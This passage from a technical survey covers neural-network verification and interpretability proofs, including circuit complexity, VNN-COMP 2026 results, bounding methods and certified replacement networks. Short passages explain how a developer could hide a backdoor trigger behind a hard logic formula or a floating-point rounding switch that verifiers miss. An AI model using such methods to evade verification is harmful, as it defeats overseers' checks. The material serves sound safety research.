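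The bound also applies only to worst-case claims. If a million prompts drawn independently from some distribution produce no failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 3 in a million. But an attacker will look for prompts outside that distribution, where the estimate doesn't apply.

### Finding the smallest model circuit

Interpretability researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, the part of the network responsible for it. They replace the activations of all components outside the circuit with fixed values and check whether the output stays the same. A smaller circuit is usually easier to understand, so they would ideally find the smallest one that works.

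Finding a small circuit that reproduces a network's behavior is hard in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on a single input. If the circuit has to work for all inputs, the problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that most complexity theorists believe is harder than NP. Even checking one proposed circuit then requires proving that it matches the network on every input.

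Weaker requirements can be much easier to meet. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the options with a toy network that has two input bits and six components. The components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines all six results with $\oplus$. Equal terms cancel, so its output is $x_2$.

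| Type of model circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Component 1 |

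Adolfi and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for finding quasi-minimal circuits. It uses binary search between the whole network, which works, and an empty circuit, which does not. For a million components it takes about 20 checks, and for a single input each check is one run of the network. Hadad and colleagues show that finding a locally minimal circuit may take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components.

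But a quasi-minimal circuit may be a poor explanation. In the toy example, four of the five components cancel each other out. Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the only explanation. Components 2 and 4 compute $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, while component 1 passes on $x_2$. Both circuits give the right output for every input, so researchers who find one small circuit cannot conclude that they have found *the* mechanism.

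### Rice's theorem and alignment

One argument that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned starts from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

An algorithm that could always detect forbidden behaviour would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ in isolation and then does something forbidden. The new program does the forbidden thing if and only if $P$ stops, so checking it for forbidden behaviour would show whether $P$ stops. If alignment is a behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, then no algorithm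 can decide it for all programs.

This is correct, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs, such as the algebraic proof that Bollig's maximum network is correct for every input. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a class of programs that always stop and accept only finitely many inputs, such as language models with a limited context length. An AI agent that can run code and store notes without limit is closer to an arbitrary program, but limiting its running time and inputs makes questions about its behaviour decidable again. The argument also has to assume a mathematical definition of alignment, because there is no agreed one.

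Developers also don't need a method that works for every program. Sälzer and colleagues point out that even when a problem is undecidable, incomplete methods, which may fail to give an answer, are still possible. A developer could deploy only the systems that a sound method certifies and reject the rest, including some that are safe. This is practical only if useful systems can pass, so developers may have to design systems that are easier to verify.

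Proving that a decision system can do without one of its inputs is in general as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. But *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) solves this problem for a small example, a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Each leaf covers a "box" of inputs that all receive the same prediction. If two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the blocks that the tree would keep, removing the other blocks loses information that the tree needs. Comparing boxes covers all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs without running the tree on each one.

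The tree turned out to need 15 of the 16 blocks. On 510 test inputs, 11 blocks had been enough, so testing alone would have suggested removing four blocks too many. But a decision tree is far simpler than a language model, and the example doesn't show that a capable language model could have a similarly convenient structure.

### Whether trained networks are hard cases

If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness implies that some networks are hard to check, but not that trained networks are among them. The proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles, and gradient descent is not normally used to produce such networks.

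Satisfiability is the usual comparison. Engineers routinely check chip designs with satisfiability solvers, sometimes using formulas with millions of variables. The same solvers fail on much smaller formulas that encode the problem of breaking a modern cipher. How hard a formula is therefore depends on its structure as well as its size.

Network verification shows a similar pattern. Katz and colleagues found that the simple method of splitting every ReLU neuron into two cases takes exponential time in practice too, so it is feasible only for very small networks. Their verifier could ignore many neurons, and it proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, despite the $2^{300}$ possible activity patterns.

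Finding circuits with guarantees is also feasible for small networks. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits in image classifiers that provably stay close to the full network's output over whole regions of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with 0.2 seconds for a method that only tests sample inputs. The faster method's circuits met the same standard in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and in as few as 9.5% on another dataset. One step in their search for the smallest circuits is NP-complete, but they note that modern solvers can often handle it.

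For language models there is less reason for optimism. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* describes transformers as largely beyond current verification tools, and Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far suggests trained networks are not easy cases. This evidence is not conclusive. A tool may fail only because a network is large, and a better algorithm may still succeed.

Even if most trained networks turned out to be easy to check, a developer could deliberately make one that is hard to check. Using the clause construction, the developer can add a few neurons that trigger a hidden behaviour only when the input encodes a solution to a difficult formula. The developer can choose the solution first and build the formula around it, and so knows the trigger. A verifier would have to solve the formula to find it, though someone inspecting the network might notice the unusual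 neurons without knowing what activates them.

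## Machine-checked proofs about one trained network

A verifier tries to prove that one network meets a specification for every input in a given set. This problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so practical verifiers usually calculate a range that is wider than the exact range of outputs but contains every possible output. If the whole range meets the specification, this proves that the network does too. If it doesn't, the network may violate the specification or the range may be too wide, and the verifier has to analyze the network further.

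### Bounding the output

The simplest method is interval propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, so its true maximum is 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. This bound is too high because the method does not account for the two neurons never both being positive.

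Splitting the inputs at 0 fixes this. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. The two halves cover all the inputs, so the sum is at most 1 for every input.

In a deep network these errors can multiply. Consider a layer that turns $x$ and $y$ into

$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}.$$

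Applying the layer twice gives back $x$ and $y$, so after 20 such layers the outputs equal the inputs, and inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs in the same range. Interval propagation adds two ranges in each layer and divides by $\sqrt2$, so its bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer and reaches $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ after 20 layers. Splitting helps little, because cutting both input ranges in half produces four cases, each with a bound of about 512.

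Linear relaxation solves this problem by storing each number as a formula in the inputs. In the example, the extra terms cancel after every second layer and the bound stays at 1. ReLU is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \lambda \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1.$$

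For the network that computes $|x|$, the two upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1, so the bound is exact without any splitting.

Other networks need both techniques. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ outputs 0 for negative inputs, rises to ½ at $x = ½$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. On inputs from −1 to 1, intervals give an upper bound of 1. The best linear relaxation uses $\lambda = ¼$ for the second neuron and gives

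$$\frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{2x-1}{4} = \frac34.$$

After a split at 0, the output is 0 in the left half. In the right half, the first neuron's output is exactly $x$, and $\lambda = ½$ gives $x - (2x-1)/2 = ½$, which is the true maximum.

This combination is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region and stops if that proves the specification. Otherwise it splits the region, or splits one ReLU neuron into its active and inactive cases, and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it has proved and continues until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. Each split neuron can double the number of parts, so tighter bounds can save a lot of computation by reducing the number of splits needed.

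The stored formulas grow because the error from each nonlinear neuron adds a new term. Verifiers can merge terms to save memory, but this makes the bounds less precise. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods sometimes make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

### The 2026 verification competition

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the regular track had 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit, which averaged a little over two minutes. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect result, and scored zero if it reached no result.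 The organisers ran the 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten teams chose a machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

Many of the specifications require local robustness, which means that the network must assign the same class to every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one given input. For images, $\varepsilon$ is usually the largest permitted change in any colour value. A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, all close to one example.

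The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and automatically adjusts the slopes $\lambda$ to tighten the bounds. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regular track had only 16 benchmarks that year.

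| Benchmark | Weights per network | Problems | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 20 min on average | 100% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
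| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has slightly more weights than the 124 million in the smallest GPT-2. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet16, but some allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16 and were much harder to verify.

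These transformers are also far simpler than a language model. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. A language model with 8 billion weights has more than 100,000 times as many weights as the larger one. The transformers classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the specifications allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255.

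Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty verifier could report a proof every time without the error being detected. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

The sentence classifiers are the competition's closest equivalent to a language application. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies a 30-number version of that vector. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting vectors. α,β-CROWN proved that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly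 in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the vectors, so a new rewording could fall outside the box.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by penalising loose bounds during training, but this tends to reduce accuracy. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. For CIFAR-10 photographs and changes of up to 2/255, the smaller of two networks classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the answer both correct and robust for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Even with this training, 5% of the 60,000 robustness checks remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

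Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, anyone who relies on a verifier to confirm that a property holds has to trust its code.

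### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds its results. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the exact answer. Consider the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) + 16{,}777{,}216.$$

With real numbers, the network outputs 0 for every $x \ge 0$. But for $x = 1$, a computer rounds the second ReLU's output to 16,777,216. If it then works from left to right, it calculates 1 − 16,777,216 + 16,777,216 and gets 1. If it adds the two positive terms first, it rounds that sum too and gets 0. The same weights and input can therefore give different outputs on machines that add numbers in a different order. A verifier could correctly prove that the real-valued network never outputs more than 0.5 for $x \ge 0$, and the program could still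 output 1.

Rounding errors are normally much smaller than this, so an accidental failure is likely only when an output is very close to the limit in the specification. But a malicious developer could feed this network only non-negative numbers and use it as a switch for hidden behaviour. The switch would be off in every proof that assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but on in the deployed program. Language models often use 16-bit numbers, which round more coarsely. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048.

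Rounding also made it hard to judge the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Suppose a specification requires the output to stay below 1, and the network's true maximum is 0.99995. One tool could prove the specification, and another could submit the input that gives 0.99995 as a counterexample. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both answers would count as correct.

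In 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy the specification's conditions exactly. They recomputed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the specification only when an error of up to 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the input still got its points, but they did not penalise tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the standard program also rounds its results and very close cases may turn out differently on another system.

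A verifier can account for rounding. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, though not on graphics processors. A guarantee for a deployed language model would also have to cover the hardware and the order of operations that its operator uses.

### Bounding attention

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation bounds $x \cdot x$ between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. Attention scores are sums of many such products, and softmax then combines all the scores.

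Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep these products as exact polynomials for as long as possible. They also use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a verifier knows that three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. From the ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first is the largest. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest by 0.2.

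Zhang and colleagues used this method to test an earlier interpretability finding about GPT-2. Other researchers had identified two attention heads in its first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend from the second occurrence of a word to the first. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this every time and the other did it 36 times. Zhang and colleagues then allowed every number in the token vectors to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that the first head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second head in only one sentence. When they allowed changes of up to 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads.

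These regions are very small. According to the paper, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The proofs for GPT-2 therefore cover small numerical disturbances of a sentence, but not the replacement of even one word.

The results for deeper layers are even weaker. The method approximates all the preceding layers with a linear function, and the researchers estimate the error of this approximation from samples, then multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. These results are not proofs, because a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, though the researchers call them sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. For the GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, the method certified 41% of cases, while attacks failed to find a counterexample in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

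*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens bounds by using exact optimisation for softmax, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does so by refining approximations that are too coarse.

### Certified replacement networks

A researcher can verify one layer of a language model instead of the whole model. Ladner and Althoff did this for replacement networks, the sparse substitutes from which interpretability researchers read features, to find out whether the features persist when text is paraphrased. For each test sentence from Wikipedia, they chose a word with many meanings and reworded the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence.

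They recorded the model's internal vectors for the paraphrases and drew the smallest box around them. They then used gradient-based search to look for the point in this box where the list of the 20 most active features changed most. The table gives the share of features on either list that were on both, in the worst layer of each model.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
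|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 27% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 70% | 45% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 62% | 35% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 47% | 18% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 54% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 56% | 25% | 21% |
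| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 37% | 18% | 12% |

In one example, a prompt asked for instructions to "culture a sample", and four of Gemma 2 2B's eight most active features were about biology. The researchers built a box from paraphrases, such as one that replaced "someone" with "somebody", and a search of the box found a point where all four features had dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on these features might miss a dangerous request. But the search can reach points that no actual sentence produces, so this doesn't show that the synonym alone would fool the auditor.

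To measure how far a replacement network can differ from the model, Ladner and Althoff joined the two into one network that outputs the difference. For a transcoder this is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(H) - \mathrm{TC}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{TC}$ is the transcoder and $H$ is its input. The verifier tries to prove that no entry of the difference exceeds a number $\delta$ anywhere in the box. If it succeeds, the program tries a smaller $\delta$, and if it fails, a larger one.

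A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, so storing a separate error term for each would take a lot of memory. The researchers instead do the whole calculation in the model's 768 dimensions, which cuts time and memory by a factor of about 32. They checked the additional steps of the soundness proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Verification took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

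In GPT-2's layer 1, the verifier proved that the sparse autoencoder's typical error was below 1 in every entry. Paraphrasing changes the model's own vectors by about the same amount, and the gap widens in later layers. The method also worked for a Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder with 131,072 features, but the bounds were looser. Only 32 of those features can be active at once, and for nearly every feature, the verifier couldn't determine whether it would be among the 32 when a sentence was fully rephrased. The median certified error for these sentences was about ten times the largest error that the search found.

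Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of possible differences. This reduced the certified error by roughly 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, and accuracy on the original sentences fell slightly. When they used boxes of the same size for all sentences, the certified error fell by between about 40% and 70% for the three larger sizes but nearly tripled for the smallest.

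After the 90% reduction, the median certified error was still about 50. The boxes extend only about 0.7 from their centres in their widest direction, so the certified error is about 70 times the variation between paraphrases. The true error may be much smaller, but nobody has proved this.

The guarantee for the features themselves is also weak. A feature certainly stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can ever reach its lowest possible value. By this test, only 2 to 3 of the original 20 features provably remain throughout the box. If $s$ features remain, the two lists share at least $s$ features and contain at most $40 - s$ different ones, so the guaranteed overlap is

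$$\frac{s}{40-s},$$

or between 5% and 8%. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose predictions are not very robust to paraphrases. A faithful replacement network could also simply lack a feature for some dangerous topic.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer. To cover the whole model, a verifier would have to show that every input in each layer's box produces an output in the next layer's box. The boxes are currently too small for this because they come from recorded paraphrases and don't include every output that the previous layer's bounds allow. At layer 6 they are about five times too small.

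Enlarging the boxes makes the bounds much worse. When the researchers increased the radius from 0.1 to 0.5, the median certified error rose from 95 to about 18,100, even though they retrained the autoencoder for each radius. They suggest using more computing time, adjusting the boxes layer by layer, or retraining the language model itself so that its layers amplify changes less. Hadad and colleagues have an easier task when they certify circuits in image classifiers, because those networks are small enough to verify from input to output.

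### A GPT-2-sized model built for verification

Another approach is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, trained a model of GPT-2's size with simpler components. It uses a variant of softmax made of straight-line pieces, and a similar variant of ReLU in the MLPs. Somani then removed the normalisation steps. The finished model's loss was 3.21, slightly higher than the 3.13 of an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same text.

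The task was to decide whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani replaced some of the attention heads with short, readable programs that determine which token to attend to, and adjusted only the weights that read out their results. This restriction was necessary because in earlier experiments with a tiny model, unrestricted training had restored the right answers by bypassing the inserted program. The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token vectors through one MLP and one program to the output.

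A solver checked four properties on 1,280 fixed prompts:

- The circuit always chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to the prompt that are irrelevant to the task don't affect the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary, because removing it gives a wrong answer for 640 of the prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

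The last property covers infinitely many vectors, but it has a simple proof. The scores for the two quotation marks are $u_1 \cdot r$ and $u_2 \cdot r$ plus constants, where $r$ is the final vector. If no entry of $r$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the difference between the scores changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $u_1 - u_2$. If the original difference is larger than that, the choice of quotation mark cannot change. For the least favourable prompt, the choice stays the same when each entry changes by up to 0.01515. All the checks together took 67 seconds.

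Somani states the limits explicitly. The proofs apply to the modified circuit, not the original model. They compare only two of the possible next tokens. They use exact fractions, so they don't directly cover the rounded arithmetic used to run the model. They also hold only for the 1,280 prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside that set. For a list this short, running the circuit on every prompt would verify the first property almost as well as a solver.

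The method also didn't transfer easily to choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, which requires the same algorithm with different symbols. The only extracted circuit that got every prompt right kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

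## Proofs and estimates that use a network's own algorithm

The verifiers in the competition apply the same kinds of bounding rules to every network, whatever algorithm it runs. Bollig's maximum network had a much shorter proof because a person had designed its algorithm. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for the same advantage in networks that had learned their algorithm in training. They worked out from the weights what the network does, then used this knowledge to shorten a proof of its accuracy.

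### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from different random starting weights, to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and it represents every number as a vector with 32 entries. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible lists.

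The network has so few parts that the researchers could multiply its weight matrices together and read the products as tables. One table gives the attention score that each number receives from the last position, where the network produces its answer. This score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next, almost regardless of which number is in the last position. After softmax, each number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it. Another table shows that the head mostly copies what it attends to, so attending to 50 raises the output score of 50.

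For the list 10, 50, 49, 3, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest output score. The list 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder because the three 49s together get 47% of the attention. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 1 in 7,000 lists contains nothing larger. The order of the list hardly matters. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

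### Longer and shorter proofs

Each theorem states that a given network is right for at least a fraction $b$ of all lists, an average-case claim in which every list is equally likely. A program computes $b$ from the weights, and a general argument shows that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, $b$ may be lower, but the bound still holds. Most of the proof is the program's calculation, so the number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length.

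The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) lists. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$, or 140 trillion, operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the list 10, 20, 50, 30 and some wrong answer, such as 49. Each number in the list moves the right answer ahead of the wrong one or behind it. After multiplying by the positive total that softmax divides by, the right answer's lead is a sum

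$$C + f(10) + f(20),$$

where $C$ is the contribution of the largest number (50) and the last one (30), and $f$ gives the contribution of any other number. Suppose the network correctly handles the lists 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Then $C + 2f(10)$ and $C + 2f(20)$ are both positive, and so is their average, which is the sum above. The network therefore also handles the mixed list correctly.

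As a result, the program only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ such combinations, and for each the program assumes the least favourable order. This "cubic" proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3%.

The "sub-cubic" proofs check numbers only in pairs, so they can't check the largest, the last and a third number together. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the program can assume the worst case for all of them at once. It also bounds the last number's direct effect on the output separately from the effect of attention. The best proof of this kind takes about $2^{21}$ operations and certifies 70.2%.

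Bounding the parts of a sum separately loses accuracy, but a simple trick recovers some of it. Suppose a program computes a lower bound on $f + g$. In case A, $f$ is 0 and $g$ averages 10. In case B, $f$ is 10 and $g$ averages 0. In both cases $g$ stays within 1 of its average, so the sum is never below 9. Adding the separate minimums of $f$ and $g$ gives a bound of only $0 + (-1) = -1$. If the program first moves the average of $g$ in each case to $f$, $f$ becomes 10 in both cases, what remains of $g$ is at least −1, and the bound is 9.

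The last column of the table estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Up to three different numbers (cubic) | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Pairs of numbers (sub-cubic) | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
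| Pairs, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Pairs, with a crude approximation of the last number's direct influence | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% | $2^{13}$ |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of equal length, bounds tended to be tighter when the network matched the explanation more closely.

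### Errors without known structure

The table of attention scores follows a very simple pattern, with its strongest component about 620 times as strong as the next. The separate matrices that produce the table also consist of a simple pattern plus a small remainder, so a program could save work by using only the simple patterns and bounding the effect of the remainders. But the bound then has to cover the case where the remainders combine in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy was vacuous. They knew no way to show that the remainders don't reinforce each other except by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

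This problem gets worse as networks get larger. Suppose a layer adds up 768 errors of equal size. If their signs are random, the total is typically about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$ times a single error, but in the worst case it is 768 times. A proof that can't exclude the worst case overstates the typical total by a factor of about 28, and if this happens in each of twelve layers, the factor grows to about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Interval bounds grow with depth for a similar reason.

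Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least none that people could understand, for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability will not be enough to make proofs about large networks both short and tight.

### Modular addition and permutations

Gross and colleagues' networks have no MLP, although MLPs are a large part of most language models. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. For every pair of inputs, the transformer correctly gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 59.

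Earlier researchers had found that such networks place numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Averaging the positions of 7 and 9 on a clock gives the direction of 8, and doubling that angle gives 16 hours, or 4 o'clock, which is the correct sum. Nobody had explained how the MLP doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2} + \varphi\right)\right) \cos(t + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(s - t).$$

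Here $s$ is the angle of the true sum and $t$ is the angle of a candidate answer, so the result is largest when the two angles are equal. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. Most neurons belong to one of four groups, and each group uses a circle with a different step size.

With this explanation, a program can bound the MLP's error without running the network on any input. In the part of the calculation that doubles the angle, the curve's slope is at most 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. The program therefore needs only one pass through the list of neurons. Its bounds on the relative error were 48% to 70%, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. In further networks that fitted the explanation well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% from a naive argument. These bounds apply only to the MLP's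 calculation and don't show how often the whole network gives the right answer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks have one hidden layer and combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. A program uses each network's weights to build an idealised network that exactly follows the researchers' explanation of how the real one works. The idealised network is symmetric enough that running it once shows whether it is right for every pair. The program then bounds how far the real network's output scores can be from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network exceeds this bound, the real network must also give the right answer.

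The program certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. For about half of the networks, the bound was 0%. Many of these did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the neurons it requires were missing. Excluding the networks that visibly did not fit raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%.

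An older explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time. Experiments that altered parts of the network had not exposed the gaps in this explanation, and Wu and colleagues got similar results when they ran these experiments on a network where the explanation could not be true. A high bound is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a bound of 0% is weaker evidence that it is wrong, because the proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

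### Estimates that presume independence

A proof has to allow for small errors all pointing in the same direction, even when this is very unlikely. In their 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu explored the alternative of treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are not.

Mathematicians often reason like this about prime numbers. Near one million, about 1 in 13.8 whole numbers is prime. If the primality of $N$ and of $N + 2$ were independent, both would be prime for about 1 in 191 values of $N$. But $N$ and $N + 2$ are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127. Each observation improves the estimate, but none proves anything about how many such pairs exist. For the 768 errors in a layer, presuming independence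 would replace the worst-case total of 768 with the typical total of 28.

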